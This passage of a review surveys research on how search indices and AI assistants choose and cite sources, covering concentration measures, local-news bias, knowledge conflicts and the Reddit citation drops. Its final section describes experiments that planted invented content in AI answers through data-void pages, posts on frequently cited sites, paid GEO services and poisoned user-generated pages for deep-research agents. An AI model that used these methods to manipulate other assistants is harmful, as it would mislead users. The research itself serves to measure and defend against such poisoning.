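Long before AI assistants existed, Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the Web* (2000) that search engines systematically favoured some sites over others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They doubted that competition would fix this, since users can't easily judge what a search engine has left out, and they wanted companies to disclose their ranking rules.

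Cho and Roy (2004) looked for a feedback loop in which popular pages rank high, more people find them, and some add links that raise the pages' rank further. Over several months, the most popular pages on the websites they tracked gained most of the new links, while the least popular gained almost none. Their model also predicted that a good new page would take much longer to become known if people found pages mainly through search.

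Fortunato and colleagues (2006) compared the number of links to websites with the traffic the sites received. If people only followed links at random, doubling the links would double the visitors. A simple model of search predicted about 3.5 times as many visitors, but in the actual data, doubling the links brought only about 1.7 times as many. The researchers attributed this to people searching for different things. A specific query matches few pages, so an obscure page can rank first among them.

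The two results are compatible, because Cho and Roy measured which pages gained links and Fortunato and colleagues measured which pages got visitors. The sources an assistant finds depend heavily on its queries. If it turns one question into five narrow searches, it may reach obscure pages that a person would never have found. But if it rewrites a million people's different questions into the same few phrases, it loses the variety that Fortunato and colleagues thought protected small sites.

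*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent comparison of the sources that AI services and search engines show. The researchers sent 55,936 queries, mostly based on topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025, to Google, Bing and six AI services. They compared the domains cited by the AI services with those on the search engines' first pages. The AI answers cited 4.3 pages on average, compared with 10.3 for the search engines. Across all queries, 38% of domains appeared in both kinds of search and 37% appeared only in AI answers.

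To measure concentration they used the Gini index, which economists use for income inequality. For n domains, where xᵢ is the number of times a service cites domain i and x̄ is the average, it is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

G is 0 if a service cites every domain equally often, and it approaches 1 as a few domains receive nearly all the citations. With four domains and 100 citations, G is 0 if each domain gets 25. If one domain gets 97 and the others get one each, G is 0.72.

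All six AI services had a lower Gini index than Google and Bing, which suggests that they spread their citations more evenly. But only Gemini and Grok differed from both search engines by a statistically significant margin. ChatGPT differed significantly from Google but not from Bing, and the other three did not differ significantly from either. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Gemini's and Grok's results are partly explained by how often they cited nothing, which was in 38% of Gemini's answers and 82% of Grok's. A service that cites less has fewer chances to cite the same site repeatedly.

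The study's 37% figure shows that people see different sources in AI answers, but not that assistants reach parts of the web that search engines miss. The comparison used one query and one page of results, while an assistant may run several searches and read past the first page. A domain that Google ranked eleventh would therefore count as unique to AI search.

For news about Latin America, Kerche and colleagues measured source diversity across answers rather than within them. If you pick two of a system's responses at random, then one news outlet from each, C is the chance that the two outlets are the same. The effective number of outlets is 1/C, which works like the effective number of suppliers. A value of 100 means that sources repeat as often as if the system drew evenly on 100 outlets.

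On questions in English about a single country, all four language models had a lower effective number of outlets than the search engines. In Spanish, Portuguese and French, GPT-4o mini and Perplexity's Sonar were also less diverse than the search engines, but Grok 3 was more diverse, partly because the search engines were less diverse in local languages. Across all nine countries, Google's effective number of outlets was 124 for English speakers in the United States and 76.5 for local users. The models in this test are now old, and two of them were small, cheap versions.

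More recent models also differ greatly from one another. For *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected 3,077 questions that people had asked chatbots and gave them to three models with search on. On the questions that needed analysis or judgement, GPT-5.4 retrieved pages from 1,338 domains, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 6,602 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10,033. Because these gaps are so large, an average for "AI search" is a poor guide to any particular assistant.

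### Local news and American defaults

Kerche and colleagues also measured how much of the news came from domestic outlets. For local users searching in their own language, the search engines returned 41.3% domestic outlets on average. The language models returned 3.6 to 11.6 percentage points less, with Perplexity the lowest at about 30%. Domestic outlets averaged more than half only in Brazil and Argentina. Nobody knows the ideal share, since foreign coverage can be valuable where local media are weak or under pressure. But a Peruvian who switches from a search engine to an assistant will probably read less Peruvian reporting.

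Ceron and colleagues tested for a related bias by running the same questions with search off and on. They counted an answer as a failure if it assumed American laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question pointed to the United States. For example, a reader in Kenya who asks how to dispute a medical bill should not get an answer that assumes American insurance. The overall failure rate rose from 9.13% without search to 13.13% with it, even though search gives the model access to pages from other countries.

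Only Gemini improved significantly with search. The statistical test looked only for improvements, so it can't show whether the overall rise was more than chance. All the questions were in English, and another language model judged the answers, catching about three quarters of the failures that human judges had marked. The result is strong enough to reject the claim that search reliably corrects American bias, but too weak to show that search generally makes it worse.

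### Separating the index from the assistant

A skewed set of citations could come from the index, the assistant's queries or its choice among the results. The studies differ in how much of this process the researchers could see.

| Study | What the researchers observed | What they could isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen Lab | Search results, without an AI model | The search company's censorship |
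| Huang and colleagues | Rankings of matched human and machine texts | The preferences of individual rankers |
| Ablove and colleagues | Links sent to the browser, then the answer | Blocking after retrieval |
| Zhang and colleagues | Citations and first-page search results | Neither the index nor the assistant |
| Kerche and colleagues | Search results, and the pages that models retrieved (for GPT, only those it cited) | The bias already present in ordinary search |
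| Ceron and colleagues | Answers with search off and on | The effect of search as a whole |

The Latin American figures come closest to separating the effect of search from that of the models. About 59% of the news outlets in ordinary search results were foreign, and the share was 4 to 12 percentage points higher in the models' answers. That suggests most of the shortage of local news comes from the web and the search engines. But the split is approximate, because Kerche and colleagues did not know which index each model searched or what queries it sent.

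Zhang and colleagues' data shows that the assistant also affects which sources a model sees. Google Search, AI Mode and Gemini all use Google's index, yet at least 30% of their domains differed. The index alone can't explain this difference, but Gemini's faster and more limited retrieval might explain some of it.

Copilot runs on Bing, but in their data its answers included on average only 7.8% of the domains on Bing's first page, compared with 17.8% of those on Google's. Someone trying to identify Copilot's index from its citations would therefore have wrongly picked Google.

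## How far search results determine what a model asserts

Search results only partly determine what a model asserts, because its answer also depends on what the model does with them. Two assistants can draw different conclusions from the same page, and one assistant can reach the same conclusion from two quite different sets of pages.

### The two factors

The probability that model M asserts claim c in reply to question q, using index I, is:

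P(c | q, I, M) = Σ_R P(R | q, I) × P(c | R, q, M)

R is a set of search results. The sum covers every set the model might receive, including the empty set when it doesn't search. P(R | q, I) is the probability that index I returns R for question q, and P(c | R, q, M) is the probability that model M asserts claim c after receiving R.

Suppose a model is asked whether Ulvexa is safe for children, and the search index returns only the seller's pages 80% of the time and adds a pharmacist's warning the other 20%. The model calls Ulvexa safe in 70% of answers without the warning and 10% of answers with it, so the overall probability that it calls Ulvexa safe is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If the index owner drops the pharmacist's page, that probability rises to 0.70. If the developer instead trains the model to give sellers' claims less weight, so that it calls Ulvexa safe in only 30% of answers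 without the warning, the overall probability falls to 0.26.

Index owners affect the first factor by deciding which pages to include and how to rank them. Developers mostly affect the second, but they also affect the first, because they choose the supplier and the filters, and their model writes the search queries. Strictly speaking, the first factor therefore depends on M too.

The formula also gives the effect of replacing index I₁ with index I₂:

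Σ_R [P(R | q, I₂) − P(R | q, I₁)] × P(c | R, q, M)

The choice between two search indices has no effect on what a model asserts if both return the same results equally often, or if the model would give the same answer whatever it received. The effect is large only where the results differ and the model's answer depends on the difference.

### How often results reach the model

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws on conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The assistants searched the web in about 6% of the 845,000 exchanges. In most of these exchanges, therefore, no search index could have affected the answer, although the share involving a search has been rising and many conversations with chatbots are about writing or code.

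The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3 searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash on 584, Grok 4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Developers' instructions account for some of the difference. When o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, received GPT-5.3's instructions about when to search, it searched on 478 prompts instead of 634. But GPT-5.3 searched on only 169 with o4-mini's instructions, so most of the gap between the two came from the models themselves.

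Searching more did not reliably produce better answers. On the prompts where each model had chosen to search, Amani and colleagues compared its answers with search on and off, using a language model to grade them out of 5 for factual accuracy. Search raised GPT-5.3's average from 2.81 to 3.50, Grok's from 3.30 to 3.81 and DeepSeek's from 2.50 to 3.13, while Claude's fell slightly, from 3.41 to 3.29. The grader came within one point of human graders only 67–77% of the time, so Claude's small drop deserves little weight, but Claude clearly gained much less than the others. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) similarly found that most searches by the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B helped only when the model lacked the information, even when Perplexity supplied the results.

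### Whether the provider determines the sources

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. It used 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people answer each other's questions on subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and programming. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, the researchers put every question to every model with search on, then downloaded the cited pages. They removed the citations they couldn't check, which left 761,495.

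GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded each citation from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Alignment is how well the page's purpose fits what the user wanted. Suitability is whether that type of source is credible for the subject. For example, a personal blog is credible for a recipe but not for a drug dose. Fidelity is whether the page supports the sentence that cites it. A grade of 1 or 2 counted as a failure, and 30.6% of citations failed on fidelity, 27.1% on suitability and 5.1% on alignment. The grades agreed well with those of human annotators.

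| Model | Citations to official institutions | Citations to blogs and social media | Suitability failures | Fidelity failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.8% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 31.2% | 13.0% | 14.2% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.8% | 34.5% | 31.7% | 13.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 31.8% | 30.1% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.3% | 32.9% | 30.1% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 33.3% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
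| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 19.3% | 26.0% | 24.6% | 42.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 19.8% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 40.5% |
| Sonar | 15.8% | 33.7% | 30.0% | 34.1% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 13.3% | 36.2% | 31.5% | 18.0% |

Models from the same provider mostly cited similar kinds of sources, whatever their size. Claude Sonnet gave more than twice as many citations per answer as the smaller Claude Haiku, but the two cited nearly the same mix of source types. Reasoning made Perplexity's Sonar much more faithful to its sources but did not make the sources more suitable. Differences between providers accounted for 96% of the variance in alignment and suitability and 88% of the variance in fidelity. Seo and colleagues conclude that source selection depends more on the provider's search infrastructure than on the model.

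The 88–96% figures describe differences between the ten models' averages, and individual citations vary far more than those averages do. One Claude answer may cite a hospital and the next a fitness blog. Which of the ten models produced a citation explains only about 9% of the variation in fidelity, 4% in suitability and 0.3% in alignment, and the provider alone can't explain more than that. Even if the ten models were paired at random, differences between the pairs would be expected to account for about 44% of the variance in the models' averages. The real figures are well above that, so the similarity within providers is probably not due to chance.

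The cause of the similarity is harder to establish. A provider's two models may share an index, but they also share the software that rewrites queries and filters results, much of their training, and perhaps the developer's preferences about sources. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate the effects of retrieval from those of generation. If GPT-5 cites government sites because OpenAI trained it to look for them, changing the index might make little difference.

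The table gives two reasons to doubt that the index explains everything. GPT-5 cited official institutions a third more often than GPT-5 mini, and blogs less than half as often, although Seo and colleagues treat the two as sharing a search system. Claude and Gemini had almost identical suitability failure rates, even though there is no sign that Claude uses Google's index. Large indices may return similar types of pages, and OpenAI's models may select from them differently.

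A separate problem is that the fidelity figures may exaggerate the gap between Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic and Google return the exact passage that a citation supports, but for OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity the researchers took a two-sentence window around each citation marker. If that window includes a neighbouring sentence that the source doesn't support, a sound citation can look unfaithful.

Models can cite very different sources and still assert the same thing. One question in the dataset was how much vitamin A a gram of fish oil contains. All ten models answered that ordinary supplements contain a negligible amount. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while Google's and Perplexity's cited marketing blogs. Citations can also leave out sources that shaped an answer, since Amani and colleagues found claims that came from search results the answer never cited.

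### Giving every model the same results

An experimenter can isolate the second factor by giving every model the same saved search results, a design called frozen retrieval. *Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) used this design to test seven model configurations on facts that had changed after the models' training. For example, PayPal replaced its chief executive, Alex Chriss, on 1 March 2026. A model that relies on what it learned in training will name the wrong person, so the right answer has to come from the search results.

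For each of 223 facts, every model received the same list of ten Brave results, with titles, addresses and snippets, and could open the pages. With search off, the models correctly judged 46–58% of claims, excluding those they declined to judge, which is about as good as guessing. Search raised the figure by 27–42 percentage points. When the models had to supply the fact themselves, they were right 86–95% of the time with search on.

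This is strong evidence that search results can determine what a model asserts when its stored knowledge is out of date. The gain from an ordinary search is probably smaller, because the researchers always included the page with the right answer in the list. Brave's own top ten lacked that page for 62 of the 223 facts.

Given identical lists of search results, the models differed widely in how often they opened a page. GPT-OSS-120B answered from snippets alone in 2.6% of cases, and the small model Qwen3-8B did so in 76%. Answers from snippets alone were out of date 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. They also had more citations to pages that contradict the answer (6.4% against 2.3%). In sports, 20% of the open-weight models' snippet-only answers were out of date. For 70% of the sports facts, at least one snippet still gave the player's old club.

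Part of that difference is because weaker models open fewer pages, so Walters and colleagues ran a more direct test with 50 false claims that named an athlete's former club. Gemma 4 31B accepted 14 of the claims when it had to find the athlete's Wikipedia page in the list, and none when the page was already in its prompt. GPT-OSS-20B went from accepting 11 of 47 to 1 of 50. Qwen3-8B improved less, from 16 to 8 of 49, so it sometimes gave the old club even with the correct page in its prompt.

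GPT-5.6 Luna, the one proprietary model, answered from snippets in 54% of cases with OpenAI's own search, but in only 10% with the frozen results. It still judged more claims correctly with OpenAI's search (97.5%) than with the frozen results (89.6%). How much a model reads evidently depends on the search tool as well as the model, and good snippets can be enough to judge a claim correctly. When they are, the index owner has more influence than ranking alone would give it, because it also chooses the few lines of text the model relies on.

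### Replacing the search supplier

In principle, changing the search supplier while keeping the model constant isolates the supplier's effect. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5.4 the same 100 difficult questions three times, once each with search results from Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl. The agent used the same tool to open pages in all three runs. It got 25 questions right with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl.

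The versions had similar totals but did not all answer the same questions correctly. For 44 of the questions, at least one version was right, so changing the supplier often coincided with a right answer becoming wrong. But an agent can answer a hard question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next even with the same supplier. Selvam and Ghosh ran each version only once, so it is impossible to tell how many of the changes came from the supplier. The similar totals also do not prove that the suppliers are equally good, because with only 100 questions the true difference could be as much as nine or ten questions.

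The evidence the agent received differed more clearly. Before the agent opened any pages, Brave's results contained enough to answer 30 of the questions, compared with 16 for each of the others. Brave also supplied about three times as much text as Firecrawl, which may explain most of the difference. Even counting the pages it opened, the agent using Firecrawl found a source with the answer for only 19 questions, but it answered 26 correctly. So for at least seven questions, it must have combined several pages, used stored knowledge or guessed.

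*Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers* (2025) found a bigger difference in accuracy in an earlier test. On GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, its web-browsing agent solved 57.0% of the tasks with Brave, 58.2% with Exa and 64.2% with Tavily. But Tavily's results came with an answer written by a language model, which the researchers give as a main reason for its lead. If they are right, we can infer little from the gap about which pages Tavily found. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a test of factual accuracy, avoids this problem by giving every model the same Brave search.

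*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) describes a smaller swap, in which Perplexity's Sonar Pro replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the writer of fact-check reports on 30 English and 30 German political statements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Large received the reports with instructions to interpret each statement charitably. Dietrich measured how often they kept to that role, not whether they were right. On the German statements, Claude kept to it in 48% of runs with Gemini's reports and 33% with Perplexity's. The other three comparisons showed no significant change.

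Perplexity's reports listed more contradictions per German statement (2.5 versus 1.3), which may explain why Claude became less charitable. The result is statistically significant (p = 0.007), but the test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treated five runs on the same statement as independent. The swap also changed both the model that wrote the fact-checks and the sources it used.

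These tests show that the choice of search supplier can change the evidence a model receives and sometimes its answers. None of them measures the effect of the index alone, because suppliers also differ in how much text they send and how they prepare it. A better test would keep the amount and preparation of text the same across suppliers and ask every question more than once.

Finding that several assistants make the same mistakes can't replace such a test. In *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested nine Chinese systems on about 12,000 yes-or-no questions: three search engines, three AI summaries built into them, and three language models with search off. All nine, including the models without search, did worse when the right answer was no. The search engines' top results gave the right answer for over 88% of the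 "yes" questions but only 32–45% of the "no" questions. Two assistants can therefore make the same mistakes because they share an index, because they learned from similar text, or because the question is hard.

### When a page contradicts stored knowledge

Researchers call a disagreement between a model's stored knowledge and a retrieved page a knowledge conflict. Early experiments reached very different conclusions about which one models follow. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which models kept to their stored answer 47% of the time, and a 2024 study in which they followed the text 96% of the time. The 2021 study only replaced one name in a passage with another, while the 2024 study used fluent passages written to support the false answer. Models accepted a claim more often when the passage supported it better.

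The number of passages also matters. In a 2022 study that gave models 50–100 passages per question, they answered from memory less than 3.6% of the time. When passages disagree, models tend to favour those that match what they learned in training. *MillStone* (2025) describes a 2024 test that found the same preference using 533,000 pairs of claims and evidence. The larger models in that test also gave more weight to evidence that came later in the prompt.

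Newer models don't consistently follow the source a task calls for. In *Task Matters* (2025), when GPT-5.2 had to answer from a passage, its accuracy fell by about 31 points if the passage implausibly contradicted its stored knowledge, because it kept returning to that knowledge. When it had to answer from stored knowledge, a plausible false passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. People who ask an assistant a question rarely specify which source they want it to use.

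A retrieved page most easily changes a model's answer when the model has little stored knowledge of the subject. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) summarises research showing that models rely on memory for well-known facts and on retrieved text when they are uncertain. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds that they often follow text that is coherent and sounds authoritative, though newer models may resist more because they check claims against their stored knowledge. This check can protect a parent who asks about vitamin D, but it can't do much for one who asks about Ulvexa, because the model has no stored knowledge of it to compare with the seller's pages.

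Walters and colleagues examined how three open-weight models internally process a page that contradicts their stored knowledge. A language model processes text in successive layers, and a technique called the logit lens estimates which word the model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The researchers used it, with a related method, on prompts that falsely gave a player's old club as the current one and included a page naming the new one. The page therefore contradicted the prompt as well as the model's stored knowledge. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, the new club scored higher at first in the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had raised the new club's score without lowering the old one's enough. GPT-OSS-20B showed the same reversal, while in Gemma 4 31B the old club led throughout.

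### Reddit and the hundred-result limit

In September 2025, Google, the owner of a search index, seemed to alter a competitor's answers by accident. Around 10 September, it removed a setting, num=100, that put up to 100 search results on one page. Many SEO tools and data providers relied on this setting, according to Search Engine Journal. Within days, ChatGPT was citing Reddit far less.

Two marketing companies measured the fall in how often ChatGPT cited Reddit. Semrush, which sells SEO software, tracked the sites cited by ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. According to a summary of its data by the SEO firm Stan Ventures, Reddit appeared in nearly 60% of ChatGPT's answers in early August and in roughly 10% after a steep drop in mid-September. Wikipedia fell from above 55% to under 20%. NP Digital's *Reddit’s AI Visibility Drop-Off* (2025) reports that Reddit fell from around 8% to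 under 2% across 75,000 prompts. The starting points are so far apart that the two companies must have used very different prompts, and neither figure is a good estimate for ChatGPT as a whole. But both companies found a drop at roughly the same time.

The popular explanation is that ChatGPT's suppliers scraped Google a hundred results at a time, and that once each request returned only ten, ChatGPT stopped receiving the many Reddit threads that ranked below the top ten. This explanation fits the timing and the evidence from that summer that Google's results were reaching ChatGPT.

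Other facts fit that explanation less well. Wikipedia often ranks near the top of Google's results, so it should have lost few citations. Perplexity, which had also been a customer of a company that scrapes Google, changed only slightly in Semrush's data, though it has its own index to fall back on. Another possible explanation is that OpenAI decided in the same week to rely less on sites that anyone can edit. Either explanation could account for Forbes and LinkedIn gaining citations as Reddit and Wikipedia lost them.

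Reddit later recovered. The marketing agency Seer Interactive found in *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* that Reddit and Wikipedia were gaining share in ChatGPT again by January 2026. Hello Partner's *Reddit Relegated from Prime Real Estate Position in ChatGPT Citations* cites Semrush data that ranked Reddit as the most-cited site across ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI products at one point in 2026. The recovery could have happened because scrapers adapted by requesting ten pages of ten results, at greater cost, or because OpenAI reversed a decision of its own.

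Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell again in August 2026. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports figures from Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, which show that the share averaged 3.83% from 18 July to 7 August and 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. In Google's AI Overviews, Reddit's citations fell by only 11%. A smaller dip in ChatGPT's citations of Reddit came first, on 8 August. According to the consultancy Something Inc., Promptwatch saw ChatGPT change how it splits questions into searches on the same day. Search Engine Journal points out that this change can't by itself explain the sharper fall six days later. Promptwatch hasn't ruled out a fault in its own data collection. OpenAI told reporters that it sets no fixed level of visibility for any site and that ChatGPT still cites Reddit.

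The first fall may have started with Google and the second with OpenAI, but we can't tell from citation counts alone whether the search results changed, the queries changed, or the model chose differently among sources. The figures also cover only links, and nobody has published a comparison of what ChatGPT asserted before and after either fall.

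## Experiments that planted text in AI answers

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity of citation counts by planting an invented name or statistic that appears on only one page. If an assistant later repeats it, the assistant almost certainly got it from that page.

Two earlier papers started this line of research. In the first GEO paper, Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages to make them more prominent in AI answers. According to Guerra and colleagues, one kind of rewrite raised the presence of fifth-ranked pages by up to 115%. In PoisonedRAG (2024), Zou and colleagues added a few false passages to a document collection, and the system that searched it then gave the attacker's chosen answers to particular questions. Both papers largely assumed that the text would reach the model, which is the hard part on the open web.

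Four studies from 2026 trace more of the process by which text on a web page ends up in an AI answer. They differ in what the attacker controls: a new page, posts on a popular site, an addition to an existing discussion, or one sentence in an article.

### New pages on empty topics

Guerra and colleagues tested an attacker who could only publish a web page in a data void. They invented 56 topics in business, health, law, politics and technology, and published one page about each. Some topics were made-up terms like Ulvexa. Others attached a harmless falsehood to a recent event, such as an explanation of why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were painted red. Others gave an outdated term a new meaning, renamed a familiar idea or described an invented conspiracy.

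Twenty-five days later, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, and received 504 answers. The planted content, or a link to it, appeared in 156 of them (31%). In 144 of those, the assistant both repeated the content and cited the page.

The site that hosted the page made the biggest difference. Pages on an established site, which other sites already linked to, reached 56% of answers. Pages on new sites reached 29% if the researchers had submitted them to Google, and none if they had left crawlers to find them. The most likely reason is that no index contained those pages.

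The assistants had similar overall rates, at 33% for Gemini and 30% for each of the other two, and the statistical analysis ruled out a large difference. But the site hosting the page affected Gemini and ChatGPT differently. A page on the established site reached 78% of Gemini's answers and 38% of ChatGPT's, while a page on a new site that Google had indexed reached 14% of Gemini's and 43% of ChatGPT's. The assistants received questions about the same pages, so the topics can't explain this difference. Google's ranking may favour established sites more strongly than ChatGPT's mixture of suppliers does, but the study didn't test this.

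The planted content appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 34% of answers to excited ones, but these differences could be chance. Tone had a clearer effect on warnings. When an assistant cited or used the planted content, it added a warning or expressed doubt in 41% of answers to sceptical questions, compared with 16% for neutral ones. The overall rate was 26.8%, which leaves 109 of the 504 answers, or 22%, that repeated planted content with no warning.

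Pages tied to recent events had the most success, and pages about invented conspiracies had the least. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and that loaded questions may make models more cautious, but they didn't test either idea. They also included features that GEO research recommends in 46 pages and omitted them from the other ten. The features made no detectable difference, but with only ten pages for comparison, the study could have missed a small effect.

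### Posts on sites that assistants already cite

A new website has to be indexed before it can influence anyone, but an attacker can skip that step by posting on a site that assistants already cite. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University study of how well this works, first mapped where ten AI search platforms get their sources. Four (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) mainly serve the English-language web, and six (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao) mainly serve the Chinese-language web.

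In March 2026, the researchers asked each platform 120 questions and collected 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains. DeepSeek's citations were the most widely spread, with 20.5% going to its top 20 domains, compared with 70.8% for Baidu's Wenxin.

To compare the platforms' favourite sources, the researchers divided shared domains by total domains, as in the 45-day audit that Martinez reviews. This measure is called the Jaccard index:

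J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

J is 0 if the lists share nothing and 1 if they are identical. Two lists of 20 domains with seven in common contain 33 different domains, so their J is 7/33, or 0.21. The average for the platforms' top 20 domains was 0.201, so two platforms typically shared six or seven. Some pairs were much closer. Google AI and Grok, for example, shared eight of their top ten domains, for a J of 0.67.

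The low average means that a post on one site would usually reach only some platforms. It doesn't show that the platforms have separate indices, since even Google's AI products cite different domains from one another. Ownership explains part of the separation in China. Baidu's sites received 24.4% of the citations from Baidu's Wenxin, nearly 14 times their share on the other platforms, and ByteDance's sites received 25.9% of the citations from ByteDance's Doubao.

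Ordinary users can publish on many of these favoured domains, including an average of eight of each platform's top ten, though a professional may still have written any particular cited page. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 such sites, and rated the barriers low or medium on 15 of them.

The researchers then published 27 articles on nine sites. The subjects were an invented engineering concept, an invented keyboard and a real debate about AI and programming jobs. Each article contained made-up names and statistics as markers. Over the next seven days, the platforms cited the articles in 17.5% of 1,004 answers and repeated a marker in 7.5%.

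The invented concept did best, with eight of the ten platforms citing it within a week. The paper's citation rate of 62.9% excludes the two platforms that never cited the articles, and any answers the other eight gave before the day of their first citation. In all, 129 answers cited the concept. If each of the three subjects accounted for a third of the 1,004 answers, the rate for the whole week was about 39%, compared with about 9% for the keyboard.

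Ten more invented topics, each with three posts, generally reached fewer platforms than the original concept. A typical topic was cited by five platforms, one matched the original concept's eight, and one was cited by none because the platforms apparently misread its name. DeepSeek cited none of these posts. Across 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a post and 28.8% repeated a marker, compared with a marker rate of about 20% for the original concept over the whole week.

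The choice of site again mattered a lot. In five matched comparisons, an article on a frequently cited site always appeared in answers before a similar article on a rarely cited one. In one comparison, 40 posts on a self-hosted site produced no citations within a week. The researchers also deleted the original 27 articles on day 11. Some platforms were still citing them when the test ended four days later, so a stored copy can evidently keep influencing answers after the page is gone.

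Finally, the researchers paid a commercial GEO provider $14 to publicise an invented imaging technique. The provider published 13 posts on five sites within 28 minutes. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

### Edits to pages that many queries return

An attacker may be able to add text to a page that search engines already return instead of creating a new one. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) of Cornell Tech, tests this attack on deep-research agents, which are AI systems that run many searches on one question and write a long report with citations. User-generated content means pages that ordinary account holders can write or edit, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles.

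The researchers put 176 questions to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions covered 11 topics, including cancelling a subscription and choosing antivirus software. All three agents used Google results, and user-generated content made up 17–23% of the pages they retrieved.

An attacker can't predict an agent's exact searches but can look for pages that keep coming up. The study measures this with recurrence:

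ρ(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ 1[u ∈ R(q)]

Q is a set of related questions, and R(q) is the set of pages that the agent retrieves for question q. The term in square brackets is 1 if page u is in R(q) and 0 otherwise. If a Reddit thread turns up for 12 of 20 questions about cancelling a subscription, its recurrence is 0.6. On nearly every topic, at least one user-generated page turned up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube page for 11 questions that compared products.

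The researchers emulated the attack instead of editing real pages. When Google returned a chosen page, their software added a short recommendation for an invented product or business to the result before the agent received it. The emulation assumes that moderators would leave the text up and that Google would index it, neither of which is certain.

Exposure means that the agent received the altered result. An invented name can hardly appear in a report otherwise, and in these tests it never did, so:

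P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure)

When the attacker altered one page per topic, the results were:

| Agent | Exposure | Mentions after exposure | Mentions in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The paper's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports affected, but those rates cover only reports that were exposed to the planted text. Across all reports, the rates are 22–37%. For Co-STORM, 60.6% of reports were exposed and 50.6% of those were affected, which is 30.7% of all its reports.

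An agent's exposure to altered pages depends largely on the index. Altering three pages per topic instead of one raised exposure for all three agents, to 88% for STORM. After exposure, the outcome depended on the agent. The agents filtered text differently, and OmniThink, which keeps only the passages most similar to what it is writing about, was the hardest to influence.

Both factors varied by topic. After exposure, an invented roadside-assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never received an altered page, probably because health authorities and similar sources filled the results.

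The researchers later tested Co-STORM on 460 questions adapted from supplement forums, after moderators had reported real attempts at manipulation. This time they chose compounds with little authoritative evidence. Exposure was 21.5%, and 10% of all reports mentioned an invented compound. Supplements are evidently easier to target when official sources contain little information about them.

In the main test, the agents received only Reddit snippets, so the added text made up a large part of each altered result. When the researchers supplied full threads instead, the added text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 30–53% of reports after exposure.

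Commercial products may be more or less vulnerable than these agents. User-generated content received 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4% of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. The researchers didn't attack either product, because that would have meant publishing misleading text on the live web.

### One sentence in an article

An even smaller change is to mention a brand once in an otherwise ordinary article. Kriplani (2026) tested this in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection* by building IBIBench, a set of 1,000 informational articles and 60 invented brands. Language models rewrote one sentence in each article to include a brand, without praising it or telling the reader to buy it. Each article had two versions, one with a brand from its own field and one with a brand from a different field.

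The experiment ran offline. For each question, a retrieval system searched the articles for the ten best-matching passages, and a language model used them to answer. None of the questions named the brand.

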